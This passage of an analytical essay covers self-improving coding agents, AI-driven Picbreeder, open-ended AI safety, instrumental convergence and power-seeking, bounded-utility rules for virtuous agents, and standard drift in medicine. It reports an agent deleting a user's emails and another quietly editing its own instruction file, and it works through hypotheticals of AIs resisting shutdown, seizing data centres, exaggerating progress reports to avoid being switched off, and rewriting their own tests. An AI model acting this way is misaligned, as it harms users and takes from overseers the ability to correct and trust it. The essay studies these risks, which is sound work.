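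Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model never changes. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

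After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another, Polyglot. The agents had, for example, given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Many of these changes also helped with other models. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks they tried and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The gains carried over less well between benchmarks. The best agent from the Polyglot search scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the original.

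Two comparison runs help explain the improvement. In one, the original agent, rather than the agents it produced, made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on its latest working version, so one bad change held back every version after it.

The archive also let the full system recover from setbacks. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only its highest scorers would have discarded them.

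This supports the claim about stepping stones, but the search still has an objective, because the benchmark score determines which agents are likely to have descendants. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that improvement remains tied to that single objective. They also warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, self-improvement could make the problem worse with each generation.

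The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several later systems that build on this one, guides its search by the productivity of all of an agent's descendants, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's ideal machine. Guiding the search this way resembles Grietzer's condition that excellent work should tend to lead to more excellent work. But here productivity is measured by performance on a benchmark, whereas Grietzer wants each generation of practitioners to judge the work for itself.

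The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what an agent should improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code an agent can edit. The resulting agents matched the earlier system's gains on Polyglot and beat it at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They also found better ways to improve themselves, such as keeping a memory and tracking their own performance. An improvement procedure developed on paper reviews and robotics then helped produce agents that grade answers to mathematics olympiad problems.

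Zhang and colleagues say these results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The tasks, the tests and the underlying language model were all fixed.

### When a model decides what is interesting

A benchmark can measure whether a program passes its tests, but not whether a picture is interesting. Many researchers now use language models for such judgements, because the models have learned a good deal about human taste from human writing. Earle and colleagues tested this approach by rerunning Picbreeder with AI models in place of its users.

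Earle and colleagues gave their agents no overall objective. An agent, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw 100 pictures from a shared archive and either continued from one of them or started afresh. It then bred pictures for 20 generations and published one with a title. Other copies of the model rated published pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers ran each version of the experiment six times, with 2,000 sessions per run.

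In the basic version, the archives filled with dozens of slight variations on the same few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. To measure variety, Earle and colleagues had a model caption each picture and calculated how much the captions differed in meaning. The AI archive scored 0.696, barely above the 0.692 for random choices, while the human archive scored 0.730. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and concentrated more on perfecting particular forms.

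Giving agents a longer memory sometimes made the results worse. In several runs where agents could see their last ten steps, they published huge numbers of near-photographic images of drinks cans from above. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* shows that in one of these runs, every image on the top-rated list was a can lid with a perfect score of 5.00.

Giving the agents different tastes helped somewhat. Earle and colleagues had a model invent up to 1,000 personalities and gave each session one at random. With only ten personalities, the agents tended to keep to their own areas, and one that liked the colour of terracotta produced many almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000, the archive scored 0.734 for variety, slightly above the human archive.

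However, between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these large archives were dense, unreadable patterns, which rarely appeared in the other versions. Earle and colleagues suspect that the patterns work like optical illusions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both bred the pictures and wrote the captions used to score their variety. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the agents had matched people.

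### Choosing without criticising

Each of these systems has a method for choosing what to keep. Novelty search uses a distance measure, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark, and the AI version of Picbreeder uses a model's judgment. None has participants who argue about whether its method is any good.

The agents in the AI Picbreeder come closest, because they had to give a sentence or two of reasons for each decision. But those reasons were for the researchers to read. The raters were fresh copies of the model with no record of earlier decisions, so they had nothing to reply to. In a practice, someone might have seen the list of can lids and objected that the raters were confusing sharpness with quality. Others could have disagreed or started giving cans lower marks. The field Tao imagines, where mathematicians keep polishing the same classical results, needs that sort of objection too.

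The human Picbreeder is a harder case. Its users influenced one another by publishing pictures that others could take up or ignore, much as Grietzer thinks people in a healthy practice should. But newcomers didn't have to accept anyone else's standards or admit that their own taste fell short, so in that respect breeding pictures was more like strolling than learning the violin. It still produced a more varied and striking collection than the AI agents did.

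A supporter of Stanley and Lehman could conclude that a search needs many people with different tastes, and that arguing about standards adds little. The experiments can't settle this, because none of them compared a group that argued about its standards with one that didn't. The answer may also depend on the activity. A thousand people breeding the pictures they like will produce a varied archive, but if surgeons each chose treatments by personal preference, some patients would get preventable blood clots.

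The work on search supports part of MacIntyre's account. If the later aims of a practice don't resemble its earlier ones, then judging all new work by today's aims will tend to exclude what the practice needs next. So an AI that does mathematics has reason to pursue some ideas that look unpromising by current standards. It would still need a way to choose among them, and novelty is a poor guide when there are too many ways to be new, as there are outside the walls of the maze.

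### Safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that developers should deal with the risks of open-ended AI before releasing it on a large scale. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which an open-ended system will always go on to produce something less predictable. People who check such a system today therefore can't foresee everything it will produce. For example, it might make many harmless scientific discoveries and then one that helps someone make a biological weapon.

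Let $h(A)$ be the harm done by an item $A$, and let $M_t$ be what an observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk of the item is then

$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t]$$

A safety check at time $t$ is unreliable if the next items fall below the accepted risk limit $\varepsilon$ but some later item exceeds it. Sheth and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting what a system will do. Their point resembles the argument that regulators can inspect a written objective, and it also applies to practices, since an AI's standards could improve or drift after the test.

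The definition justifies somewhat less alarm than this suggests. An item can be hard to predict without being harmful, and the novelty condition applies to an observer who has stopped learning. An overseer who keeps watching should get better at predicting, because the system is also learnable. This is less reassuring if the overseer has to see a dangerous item before learning to expect it.

Sheth and colleagues also describe recent incidents with OpenClaw, a software agent that people run on their own accounts and computers. In one case, an agent began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. That seems to be a memory failure during an ordinary task, and has little to do with open-ended search. In a more relevant case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

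Researchers who favour open-ended AI had raised many of the same problems earlier. Hughes and colleagues treat solving them as a minimum requirement for any system worth building. They point out that once people can't understand what a system makes, its output is no longer learnable for them, so the system is no longer open-ended for them either. This gives developers a reason to make a system keep explaining itself to its human observers, but only if they want it to remain open-ended for people. Hughes and colleagues accept that a superhuman AI's work might remain novel and learnable to the AI itself long after people had lost track. They also say that nobody yet knows how to steer an open-ended system effectively towards an objective without making it less open-ended.

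As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in isolation with strict time limits, and the archive recorded where every change came from. They suggest that self-improvement could also be directed at safety, and that it may be worth giving such systems a part they cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest and could halt it.

A permanent evaluator of this kind would make a self-improving AI safer, but it would also make the AI less like a participant in a practice, because participants can help revise the standards for everyone's work. An AI that could rewrite its own tests would be closer to a participant, but it could also make the tests easier to pass. In their main experiments with hyperagents, the researchers let the agents rewrite how they improve themselves but not the tests.

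## Would an agent devoted to a practice seek power?

Every practice depends on things from outside it. Mathematicians need salaries and quiet rooms, and an AI mathematician would need computers, electricity and people willing to leave it running. It might try to get more of these than anyone intended, or to stop people from taking them away. Ngo objects to AIs that pursue outcomes mainly because they have an incentive to do this, so it matters whether an AI devoted to good work would have it too.

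### Why different goals call for the same means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Its best-known early advocates are Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. Even this robot would have a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Tarsney (2025), lists the usual candidates for these shared means, which include staying alive, keeping one's present goals, and gaining resources and information. Most of these are ways of having power, the ability to influence what happens.

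The thesis worries people mainly when combined with other claims. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a brilliant AI could have almost any final goal. Developers may also be unable to confirm before release that they have trained out an AI's tendency to seek power. A superhuman AI might then gain power at humanity's expense.

Counting outcomes gives a rough idea of why the thesis might be true. Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. Someone who knows nothing about the AI's goals has no reason to think it prefers any particular one of the ten, so they should think there is a 90% chance that its favourite is one of the nine that require staying on.

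Tarsney proves a more general result about agents that maximise expected utility, assuming their utilities are drawn at random without favouring any outcome. If one option lets such an agent do everything another would and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option improves its abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even take a small risk to get it.

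Most real choices add some options and remove others, as when moving to a new city makes some jobs possible and rules out others. Tarsney proves that nobody can rank all such choices by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants, so the thesis may predict little about many everyday decisions. Tarsney expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the agents people worry about most.

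Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he notes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that those who fear a catastrophe have to show that an AI would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future, not just that power would be useful to the AI.

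Thorstad also criticises counting outcomes, which plays a part in well-known theorems by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose the developers replace the off switch with "Dreamland", a large collection of states that the AI can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offers 90 ways of counting sheep and staying outside still offers nine outcomes, the same reasoning gives a 91% chance that the AI will go to Dreamland. A defender could object that a sensible AI would see all 90 as much the same, but that would make the number of outcomes, which the original argument relied on, a poor guide to what the AI will do.

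This objection weakens the counting argument more than the worry that agents will seek power. An AI trying to cure as many patients as possible would do better with more money, and we can see that without counting outcomes. Thorstad's bank example is more useful because it shows why someone might not take power that would help them. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, whereas people who won't rob banks also care about how they get their money. An agent devoted to a practice is supposed to be like these people.

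### A slightly wrong friend

In April 2025, the AI researcher Matt MacDermott asked in *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents* what happens when developers try to build such an agent and don't quite succeed. If they train an AI to maximise human flourishing and get the goal slightly wrong, the result could be disastrous, because the best way to maximise almost anything on that scale may be to take over the world first. If they instead try to train a loyal friend, they might get what MacDermott calls a "schmoyal schmend", which has a slightly mistaken idea of friendship. MacDermott asks whether there is any reason to expect taking over the world to be the best way to be a schmoyal schmend.

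The friend in MacDermott's example can still plan a birthday party, but the planning serves the friendship. Someone who overrates birthday cards will send too many of them, but it is much less clear why a small mistake like this about friendship would lead to conquest than why a small mistake about flourishing would.

One commenter replies that power is useful whatever an AI cares about, since a more powerful AI would be better able to behave virtuously. Even an AI that wanted to be an equal partner to everyone could gain power and then enforce equality on the whole world. Another reply is that this describes an AI that maximises the amount of virtue, whereas the proposal was for one that acts virtuously. An AI that forced equality on people would not be treating them as equals.

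The commenter then asks how an AI could take virtuous actions without optimising for them, which MacDermott considers the central question. An AI could work now to become capable of great virtue later, or be virtuous now and accept being less capable of it later. MacDermott finds both conceivable and concludes that the answer depends on which one training is likely to produce.

An AI that cared only about the present would have little reason to seek power. One commenter imagines a superintelligent child who wants to eat as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The child won't try to conquer the world, because there isn't time. But someone who thought only ten minutes ahead would be a poor friend, and a mathematician may spend years learning a technique before it becomes useful. Anyone who takes part in a practice has to care about the future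 to some extent, which gives them some reason to want the means to do good work later.

The idea that people should get power now to act well later is at least as old as Aristotle's *Politics*, which considers the view that supreme power is the best thing of all because those who have it can perform the greatest number of noble actions. If that were true, Aristotle says, people ought to take power from their neighbours, and fathers, sons and friends should give no thought to one another compared with gaining power. He answers that someone who breaks the law to gain power "can never recover by any success, however great" what they lost by abandoning virtue.

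Aristotle's answer is only partly reassuring because it assumes that people are roughly equal and so ought to share power. He adds that if anyone is superior both in virtue and in the ability to act on it, others should follow and obey that person. A very capable AI might decide that it fits this description, and it could be right, at least about its ability.

### Hard tasks

Another commenter on MacDermott's question points out that an agent wants only as much power as will help with what it is doing. An agent organising a birthday party, for example, doesn't need to control a government. The danger comes with tasks that are very difficult, or that an agent can always do better with a better plan. The commenter expects people to give AIs such tasks, including stopping other AIs from taking over. Getting enough power to take over the world may often be the easiest way to succeed at them.

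MacDermott suggests that an AI doing a task for the sake of a virtue might consider a narrower range of actions, but admits that this idea needs a more detailed picture of how the AI works. The commenter also thinks that MacDermott's description leaves out most of the difficulty, because developers would have to make the part of the AI that plans serve the part that cares about friendship, without the planner taking over. If they knew how to do that, they could probably use the same method to make an AI that served people directly.

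Many practices involve this kind of task, because there is always another theorem to prove or another patient to treat. Aristotle gave a reason to think they still need only limited resources. In Book I of the *Politics* (IntraText online edition), he grants that medicine pursues health without limit, but adds that "of the means there is a limit, for the end is always the limit." For example, a surgeon needs a sharp scalpel but has no use for a thousand of them.

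That is true of scalpels, but less so of computing power. An AI looking for proofs can try more approaches with twice as many computers. Each extra machine may help less than the last, but there is no obvious point at which adding more stops helping. So an AI could be devoted to mathematics and still have a use for every computer on Earth. Whether it would try to get them depends on how it weighs future work against what it would have to do now.

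### A rule with two limits

Grietzer proposes a way of making this trade-off in The Gradient. Let $x(a)$ be how good an action $a$ is by the standards of the practice, and let $F(a)$ be the total amount of good work the agent expects to do later if it takes that action. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$V(a)=u(x(a))+v(F(a))$$

where $u$ and $v$ both have upper limits and the limit on $v$ is tighter. The agent cares about its future work, but only up to a point. Grietzer mentions that a fuller version could add a third part for the good work that everyone else will do.

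Grietzer gives no numbers, so the following ones are invented. Suppose an AI mathematician rates each action from 0 to 10 as a piece of mathematics and calculates

$$V=x+\frac{3F}{F+50}$$

The fraction grows as $F$ grows, but it never reaches 3. The AI has three options this month.

| Option | $x$ | $F$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with its best current idea | 9 | 20 | 9.86 |
| Prove a duller result that will earn it more computer time | 8.5 | 60 | 10.14 |
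| Seize the world's data centres | 1 | 10,000 | 3.99 |

An agent that maximised $F$ would seize the data centres, but the AI in the example proves the duller result, as many human mathematicians do when they need a grant. Even an infinite amount of future mathematics would add only 3 points, and the AI's current idea already provides 0.86 of them. The AI will therefore never accept a drop of more than about 2.14 points in the quality of its present work, compared with carrying on as it is.

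The limit also helps with a series of small compromises. Starting from $F=20$, an action that is half a point worse is worthwhile only if it raises $F$ above about 41. Starting from 60, it has to raise $F$ above about 124, and once $F$ reaches 250, no gain is large enough. An AI that kept its gains would soon have no reason to compromise further, but one that repeatedly lost them could go on compromising indefinitely.

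The same rule applies when people want to switch the AI off. Suppose finishing its work neatly and letting them do so has an $x$ of 9 and an $F$ of 0, for a total of 9. Locking the staff out has an $x$ of 1 and keeps $F$ at 20, for a total of 1.86. But if the AI could stay on by sending a progress report that exaggerated its results, with an $x$ of 8.5 and $F$ still at 20, the total would be 9.36. An AI with this rule would refuse to use force but would still mislead people, unless it also gave dishonesty a low rating.

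An AI that gave the future unlimited weight would be dangerous even if the quality it cared about sounded safe. If it wanted to maximise its lifetime total of transparency, for example, it would have a reason to remake the world violently to stop people from one day modifying it to be less transparent. Grietzer also imagines an AI that has to trade off several such qualities when it deals with humans, and decides to kill everyone and replace them with beings that don't force it to choose.

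Under this rule, the AI in the example gives up nearly 10,000 units of future mathematics. Grietzer thinks the loss will be small in ordinary circumstances if good work itself brings the means to do more good work. For example, someone who wants to be a great actor could become President of the United States first and then have their pick of directors. They could also start in a regional theatre, act well and get invited to work with better directors. The second path would give them a reputation and skills that are useful for little besides acting, but it might take them just as far.

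Grietzer thinks people should welcome the loss in extraordinary circumstances. An AI that seized power to maximise future kindness would probably maximise something that people wouldn't recognise as kindness. That is a good reason to want AIs to follow the rule, but it doesn't make the rule easy to follow in a field where computing power matters more than reputation. In such a field, the theatre route might lead to much less good work than the presidential one, and rival developers would notice the difference.

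### What counts as doing mathematics

Seizing the data centres loses in the example because its $x$ is 1. If the AI rated it above about 7.15, it would beat the duller result. The rule's safety therefore depends on whoever or whatever produces the ratings judging that the seizure is hardly mathematics.

It is hard to say where mathematics stops. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician working on a proof is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. To help with a proof, an AI mathematician might run code in a Python console, search the web for new papers, or harvest Earth for computing power.

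One option is to define mathematics narrowly, so that it includes only the reasoning. The AI would then have no standard for the other actions it has to take. If it gave them all a low rating, it would never open the console. If it left them unrated, the standards of mathematics would not restrain it from trying to acquire computers.

Another option is to count anything the AI does for the sake of a good proof, but this brings back the maximiser, because the end is again enough to justify the means. Harvesting the Earth is also for the sake of a proof. If it inherits a rating of 9 from the theorem it leads to, it scores 11.99, higher than anything else in the table.

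Grietzer calls these questions "complex, rather than nonsensical", and hopes for something in between. A person's mathematical life may be unified enough for people to tell its own development from outside help. Reading papers is part of that development, and running a calculation probably is too. Building an office or taking a drug to improve concentration is outside help. There may be several good places to draw the line, and Grietzer thinks it would be most stable if a separate support practice handled supplies and maintenance.

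It is reasonable to expect agreement about extreme cases, which would be enough to rule out harvesting the Earth. But it would not settle cases such as an AI that rents more and more servers until other researchers can't afford any. Each rental is an ordinary thing for a mathematician to do, and the harm comes from the total. The standards of mathematics don't include taking only a fair share of servers, and by those standards a proof is just as good even if its author stole the computer.

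Medicine has better protection built in, because its standards concern how doctors treat people. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it gives everyone on Earth several kinds of tumour, because this is the quickest way to test its drugs. A system built to maximise cures might do that, but a doctor would call it monstrous medicine. When Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, it refused, and its reply gave its aim as saving lives without causing unnecessary harm. This suggests that the model had learned the objection, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an AI would do with real power.

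Even medicine's standards mainly protect patients. A hospital's AI that diverted a city's electricity to its own wards might still give its patients excellent care. Grietzer's therapist on Mars, which strips the Earth to treat one couple better, is an extreme version of the same problem, because couples' therapy has no standards for how to treat people on another planet.

Grietzer considers giving an AI the job of supporting human flourishing as a whole, so that nobody would be outside its care, but doubts that the idea of a practice still makes sense at this scale. People know what good mathematics or good therapy looks like, whereas they understand human flourishing only as many such activities going well together. An AI responsible for all of it would be hard to distinguish from the central planner that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against.

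### Virtues that apply to every action

Grietzer's main answer is that adverbial practices, such as kindness and honesty, apply to everything an agent does. The AI therapist can't escape them by classifying its work on Earth as obtaining supplies, because it would have to obtain the supplies kindly too. Likewise, the AI that exaggerates its progress to stay on is being dishonest, however good the mathematics in its report.

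Applying a standard to every action completely solves one part of the problem, because developers no longer have to decide which actions the standard covers. It also partly answers MacDermott. An AI that rates its actions for kindness would have to make a large and specific mistake before it took over the world, whereas an AI that maximises a slightly wrong outcome could do so without ever judging whether conquest is acceptable. In the invented example, the first AI would have to give a rating above 7.15 to an action that deserves a 1.

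A careful judge would seldom make a mistake that large. But a capable AI might consider a million plans and choose the one with the highest score. If its idea of kindness goes badly wrong for even one of those plans, and that plan is also expected to lead to a great deal of future kindness, the AI will tend to find and choose it. The perfect scores for drinks cans in the AI Picbreeder were a similar failure. So small errors spread evenly over all actions matter much less than rare large ones, and testers are likely to miss the rare ones.

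The virtues can also conflict. Suppose that a country's food supply is badly run, and an AI could take it over openly and gently, and feed everyone. To use invented numbers again, the AI might rate this plan 10 for kindness, 10 for honesty and 2 for respect. The average is 7.33, which would be enough to win in the earlier example if the takeover were also expected to do as much future good. If the AI went by the lowest rating instead, the plan would score 2 and lose easily, but the AI would also refuse many decent actions that were slightly tactless or not entirely frank. Grietzer defers the question of how the virtues fit together, although the answer could determine whether the AI takes over the food supply.

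So the appeal to virtue moves the problem from deciding what counts as part of a practice to rating kindness, honesty and respect. That is still progress, because people have a lot of experience judging whether someone is acting kindly and hardly any deciding whether a bus journey is mathematics. But that experience comes from judging people, whose plans are mostly familiar and whose power is limited. It includes very few cases like the food supply, where a single agent could do so much good by taking control.

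### Models trained to be virtuous

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) provides some evidence about what current models learn when developers train them on a description of virtue. It compares three constitutions, or sets of written principles. The first describes a virtuous agent in the tradition of Aristotle, who pursues excellence with honesty, justice and temperance. The second draws on what Aristotle wrote about "natural slaves" to describe a subordinate agent that leaves its goals to human authorities. The third is a general list of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant.

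The researchers used a training method called constitutional AI. A model without safety training answered a request, such as how to steal a grandfather's wallet. Another model criticised the answer using one of the constitutions and rewrote it, and the researchers then trained their model on the rewritten answers. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, and repeated the main experiments with the larger Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large. They then tested how far each model endorsed attitudes that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, and whether it acted on them in simulated tasks. These attitudes included wanting more wealth and power, self-improvement, and freedom from constant monitoring.

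The more training the virtuous models received, the more of these attitudes they endorsed and displayed. The subordinate models showed the least of them but were the easiest for users to misuse. The virtuous models were especially good at refusing to help with weapons, harassment and misinformation.

This should worry anyone who expects virtue to remove the desire for power, but it doesn't test Grietzer's rule. The virtuous constitution told the models to value their own autonomy, dignity and self-worth, along with honesty and justice, so their objections to constant monitoring are not surprising. Some of the attitudes would also be harmless in moderation. A mathematician who never wanted to improve would be a poor one, but Del Pinal and colleagues count the desire for self-improvement as a risk because of what it could lead to in an AI far more capable than people.

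The results do suggest that "virtuous" is too vague an instruction. In much of the human writing that models learn from, a person of good character stands up to arbitrary authority. Grietzer would add corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, to the virtues an AI should practise. But the AI would then have to judge whose corrections to accept, because a model that accepted correction from anyone would be as easy to misuse as the subordinate models.

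## How standards change, and how to tell improvement from drift

An AI that accepts correction from doctors will end up with roughly those doctors' standards, which is good as long as the standards are improving. But the imagined hospital department that lost interest in trials would also correct its AI, and the AI would get worse at medicine each time it accepted a correction.

A change like this is drift if nobody would endorse it on reflection and nothing in the practice corrects it. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* asks how people will select the virtues of the future, since past virtues came from cultural evolution, which involved a lot of conquest and of copying the powerful out of fear. Ngo suggests partly relying on the processes that produced today's virtues, letting different users develop different virtues in different AIs, and reasoning about what each virtue is like and what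 it leads to. Ngo thinks "cultural drift" is a misguided concept, though, because nobody would call it "policy drift" if a dictator kept imposing bad ideas. Some bad changes do have somebody behind them, and capture by outside interests raises its own problems. But a practice can also get worse without anyone pushing for it, as when surgeons read fewer trials each year.

### Explaining the old mistake

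MacIntyre's way of telling progress from decline starts with ordinary shocks. In *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (1977), he considers a man suddenly fired from a job where he thought everyone valued him, and another whose supposed friends vote to keep him out of their club. He calls such a shock an epistemological crisis. As Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, the fired man can't end his crisis just by learning the truth about his colleagues. He also has to trust his own judgement again, which requires understanding how he could reasonably have believed what he did and how it misled him so badly.

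Whole traditions of inquiry can have such crises too. In one of MacIntyre's examples, Ludwig Boltzmann derived paradoxes from classical mechanics, and Niels Bohr's theory of the atom later resolved them. According to MacIntyre, a new account ends a crisis if it solves the problems that caused the crisis, explains why the old account was vulnerable to them, and fits into the larger story of the tradition.

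The change from bed rest to early movement after surgery would pass this test. Patients who get up sooner have fewer blood clots, so the new standard solves a problem with the old one. We can also explain why surgeons mistakenly trusted bed rest. Most patients recovered after two weeks in bed, but most would have recovered anyway, and no surgeon could watch the same patient recover both ways. The change fits the rest of medicine because surgeons had always wanted their patients to recover.

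The department's later trust in its senior surgeons' memories fails the test. It solves no problem with the trials, and nobody can explain why the trials would have misled people. The change might pass if the department had discovered that the trials left out very frail patients, who made up most of the department's patients, and that bed rest helped them. The department could then explain why the trials were a poor guide to treating most of its patients.

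The test applies only when people notice that something has failed, which is a serious gap. A standard can decline so slowly that no single generation of practitioners faces a crisis. Practitioners can also welcome a change that does harm. According to Lutz, MacIntyre, a follower of Thomas Aquinas, sees the rise of the medieval philosophers Duns Scotus and William of Ockham as a decline in Catholic thought, although leading thinkers of the time considered it progress. A follower of Scotus would presumably also consider it progress.

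In a passage that Corfield quotes in *More about MacIntyre* (2006), MacIntyre says that people can claim only to have the best account so far, and that what marks an account as the best will also change. He therefore doesn't treat passing the test as proof that a standard is correct. He contrasts Shakespeare's Hamlet, who learns from his crisis to distrust certainty, with Jane Austen's Emma, who discovers her error and moves straight to a new truth. An AI would be like Emma if it replaced each hospital guideline with the next one and was equally confident in both.

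### Can a bad standard pass its own test?

People in a crisis have to judge proposed solutions by some standard, usually one they already hold. In the undergraduate thesis *Staying Grounded*, Yoston (2019) argues that this makes the test circular. People come to trust their tradition's standards because those standards help them through crises. But a bad standard could cause a series of crises, help people patch up each one, and so look more reliable every time. Yoston concludes that such standards are conventions that keep a tradition going.

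Bloodletting shows how people could mistake a harmful change for an improvement. Suppose physicians judge the treatment by the cases they remember. When a patient recovers, they credit the bleeding. When one dies, they decide they started too late, and they bleed the next patient sooner. They approve this change because they judge it in the same way that led them into the problem.

A related objection is that MacIntyre's theory depends on the standards of his own tradition, and so can't answer relativism, the view that there is no better or worse beyond what each tradition accepts. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel, 2015) argues that this objection is mistaken. MacIntyre's own reply starts from the claim that beliefs are about real things and are true when they conform to them. He accepts that people never see facts free of all theory. But their expectations can still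 fail, and a tradition can conclude by its own standards that a rival has explained its failure better than it can.

This reply works well for bloodletting because the physicians already wanted their patients to live. In 1835 the Paris physician Pierre Louis published *Researches on the Effects of Bloodletting*, which included 77 patients with pneumonia. Of the 41 patients first bled within four days of falling ill, 18 died, compared with 9 of the 36 first bled later. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison counted against the advice to bleed sooner. Physicians could see this without giving up any of their aims, by counting cases they would otherwise have forgotten.

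MacIntyre also argues that people can call one scientific theory better than another only if they can tell a true history that includes both. Critics can check such a history, and Louis's figures helped to show that the bleeders' history of their own success was false. But somebody has to keep records and be willing to look at them, and Yoston is right that the definition of a tradition doesn't guarantee this.

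### Aims, methods and theories

Louis changed how doctors argued as well as what they believed about bleeding. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan made this kind of change central to *Science and Values* (1984). He opposed the view that scientists settle disputes about theories by appealing to methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to aims. On that view, scientists who disagree about aims have nothing left to appeal to, so the choice of aims becomes a matter of taste or convention.

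Laudan replaced this ladder with what he called a reticulated, or net-like, model. In this model, theories, methods and aims constrain one another, and people can use what they know about any two to criticise the third. For example, doctors learned that patients often feel better simply because they expect a treatment to work. This discovery about patients changed the method for testing drugs. Researchers began giving some patients a dummy pill and not telling anyone in the trial who had received it.

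On this model, aims can fail in two main ways. People may learn that they can't achieve an aim, or couldn't tell if they had. Physicians had to give up the aim of balancing a patient's four humours once it became clear that health didn't depend on them. People may also find that their stated aims don't match the work they admire. Many eighteenth-century scientists said science shouldn't speculate about things nobody could observe, yet they valued theories about invisible fluids and ethers. Some of them eventually changed their account of what science was for.

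Critics can use Laudan's model before a crisis, which helps with slow changes. The drifting department has changed its method, so a critic can ask whether any new theory or aim supports the change. None does, and research on memory counts against it, because people tend to remember striking successes. An AI could run a similar check whenever its instructions changed, looking for the discovery behind the new rule and asking people for one if it found none.

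Freedman defended Laudan in earlier work, but *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (Freedman, 2006) argues that anyone who treats the methods and aims of science as Laudan does has to accept a kind of relativism. Two communities could start with different aims, sensibly correct their theories and methods, and never come to agree. Laudan's demand that aims be achievable is itself a standard that a community could reject. So neither philosopher offers a test that an AI could apply without relying on standards it already has. They do offer a way to tell a change that has reasons behind it from one that has none, which is enough to catch many cases of drift.

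### How often medicine reverses itself

Medicine gives some idea of how often a practice needs to change its standards. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 tested a medical practice, and 363 of those tested something doctors were already doing.

| Result for the established practice | Articles | Share |
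|---|---|---|
| Reversed: no better than, or worse than, a lesser or older alternative | 146 | 40.2% |
| Reaffirmed | 138 | 38.0% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 21.8% |

The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Still, it would be reckless to give an AI the standards of 2001 and expect them to last.

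One of the best-known medical reversals of the 2000s concerned blood sugar in intensive care. *Intensive Insulin Therapy in Critically Ill Patients* (Van den Berghe et al., 2001) compared tight control of blood sugar with usual care at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. In intensive care, 4.6% of the patients under tight control died, compared with 8.0% of the others. Many hospitals then adopted tight control. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators, 2009) later tested a similar blood sugar target in about 6,100 patients at many hospitals. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of the others.

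Suppose a hospital had installed an AI in 2002 to give insulin and told it to keep blood sugar within the tight range for as much of the day as possible. In 2009, the AI would have had no reason to change, because the patients under tight control in the new trial had blood sugar closer to the target and so did better by its measure. If the AI had caused as much harm as the trial found, about 26 more patients in every thousand would have died while its score stayed high.

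Defenders of fixed objectives can fairly reply that the hospital should have fixed its final goal instead of an intermediate target. An AI with the objective of keeping patients alive would have dropped the tight target after reading the trial. In many medical reversals, doctors similarly gave up a method and kept their goal. These cases are a strong argument against fixing intermediate standards, but a weaker one against fixing final goals.

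The AI might also have been right to keep the target. In the 2009 trial, 6.8% of patients under tight control had severe drops in blood sugar, compared with 0.5% of the others, and a machine that adjusted insulin every few minutes might prevent most of these drops. The Leuven patients were also unusual, since most were recovering from heart surgery and many received a lot of sugar through a drip. An AI that took part in medicine could put forward either explanation and suggest a trial, while an AI that only maximised time in range would have no reason to do so.

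### What a trial should count

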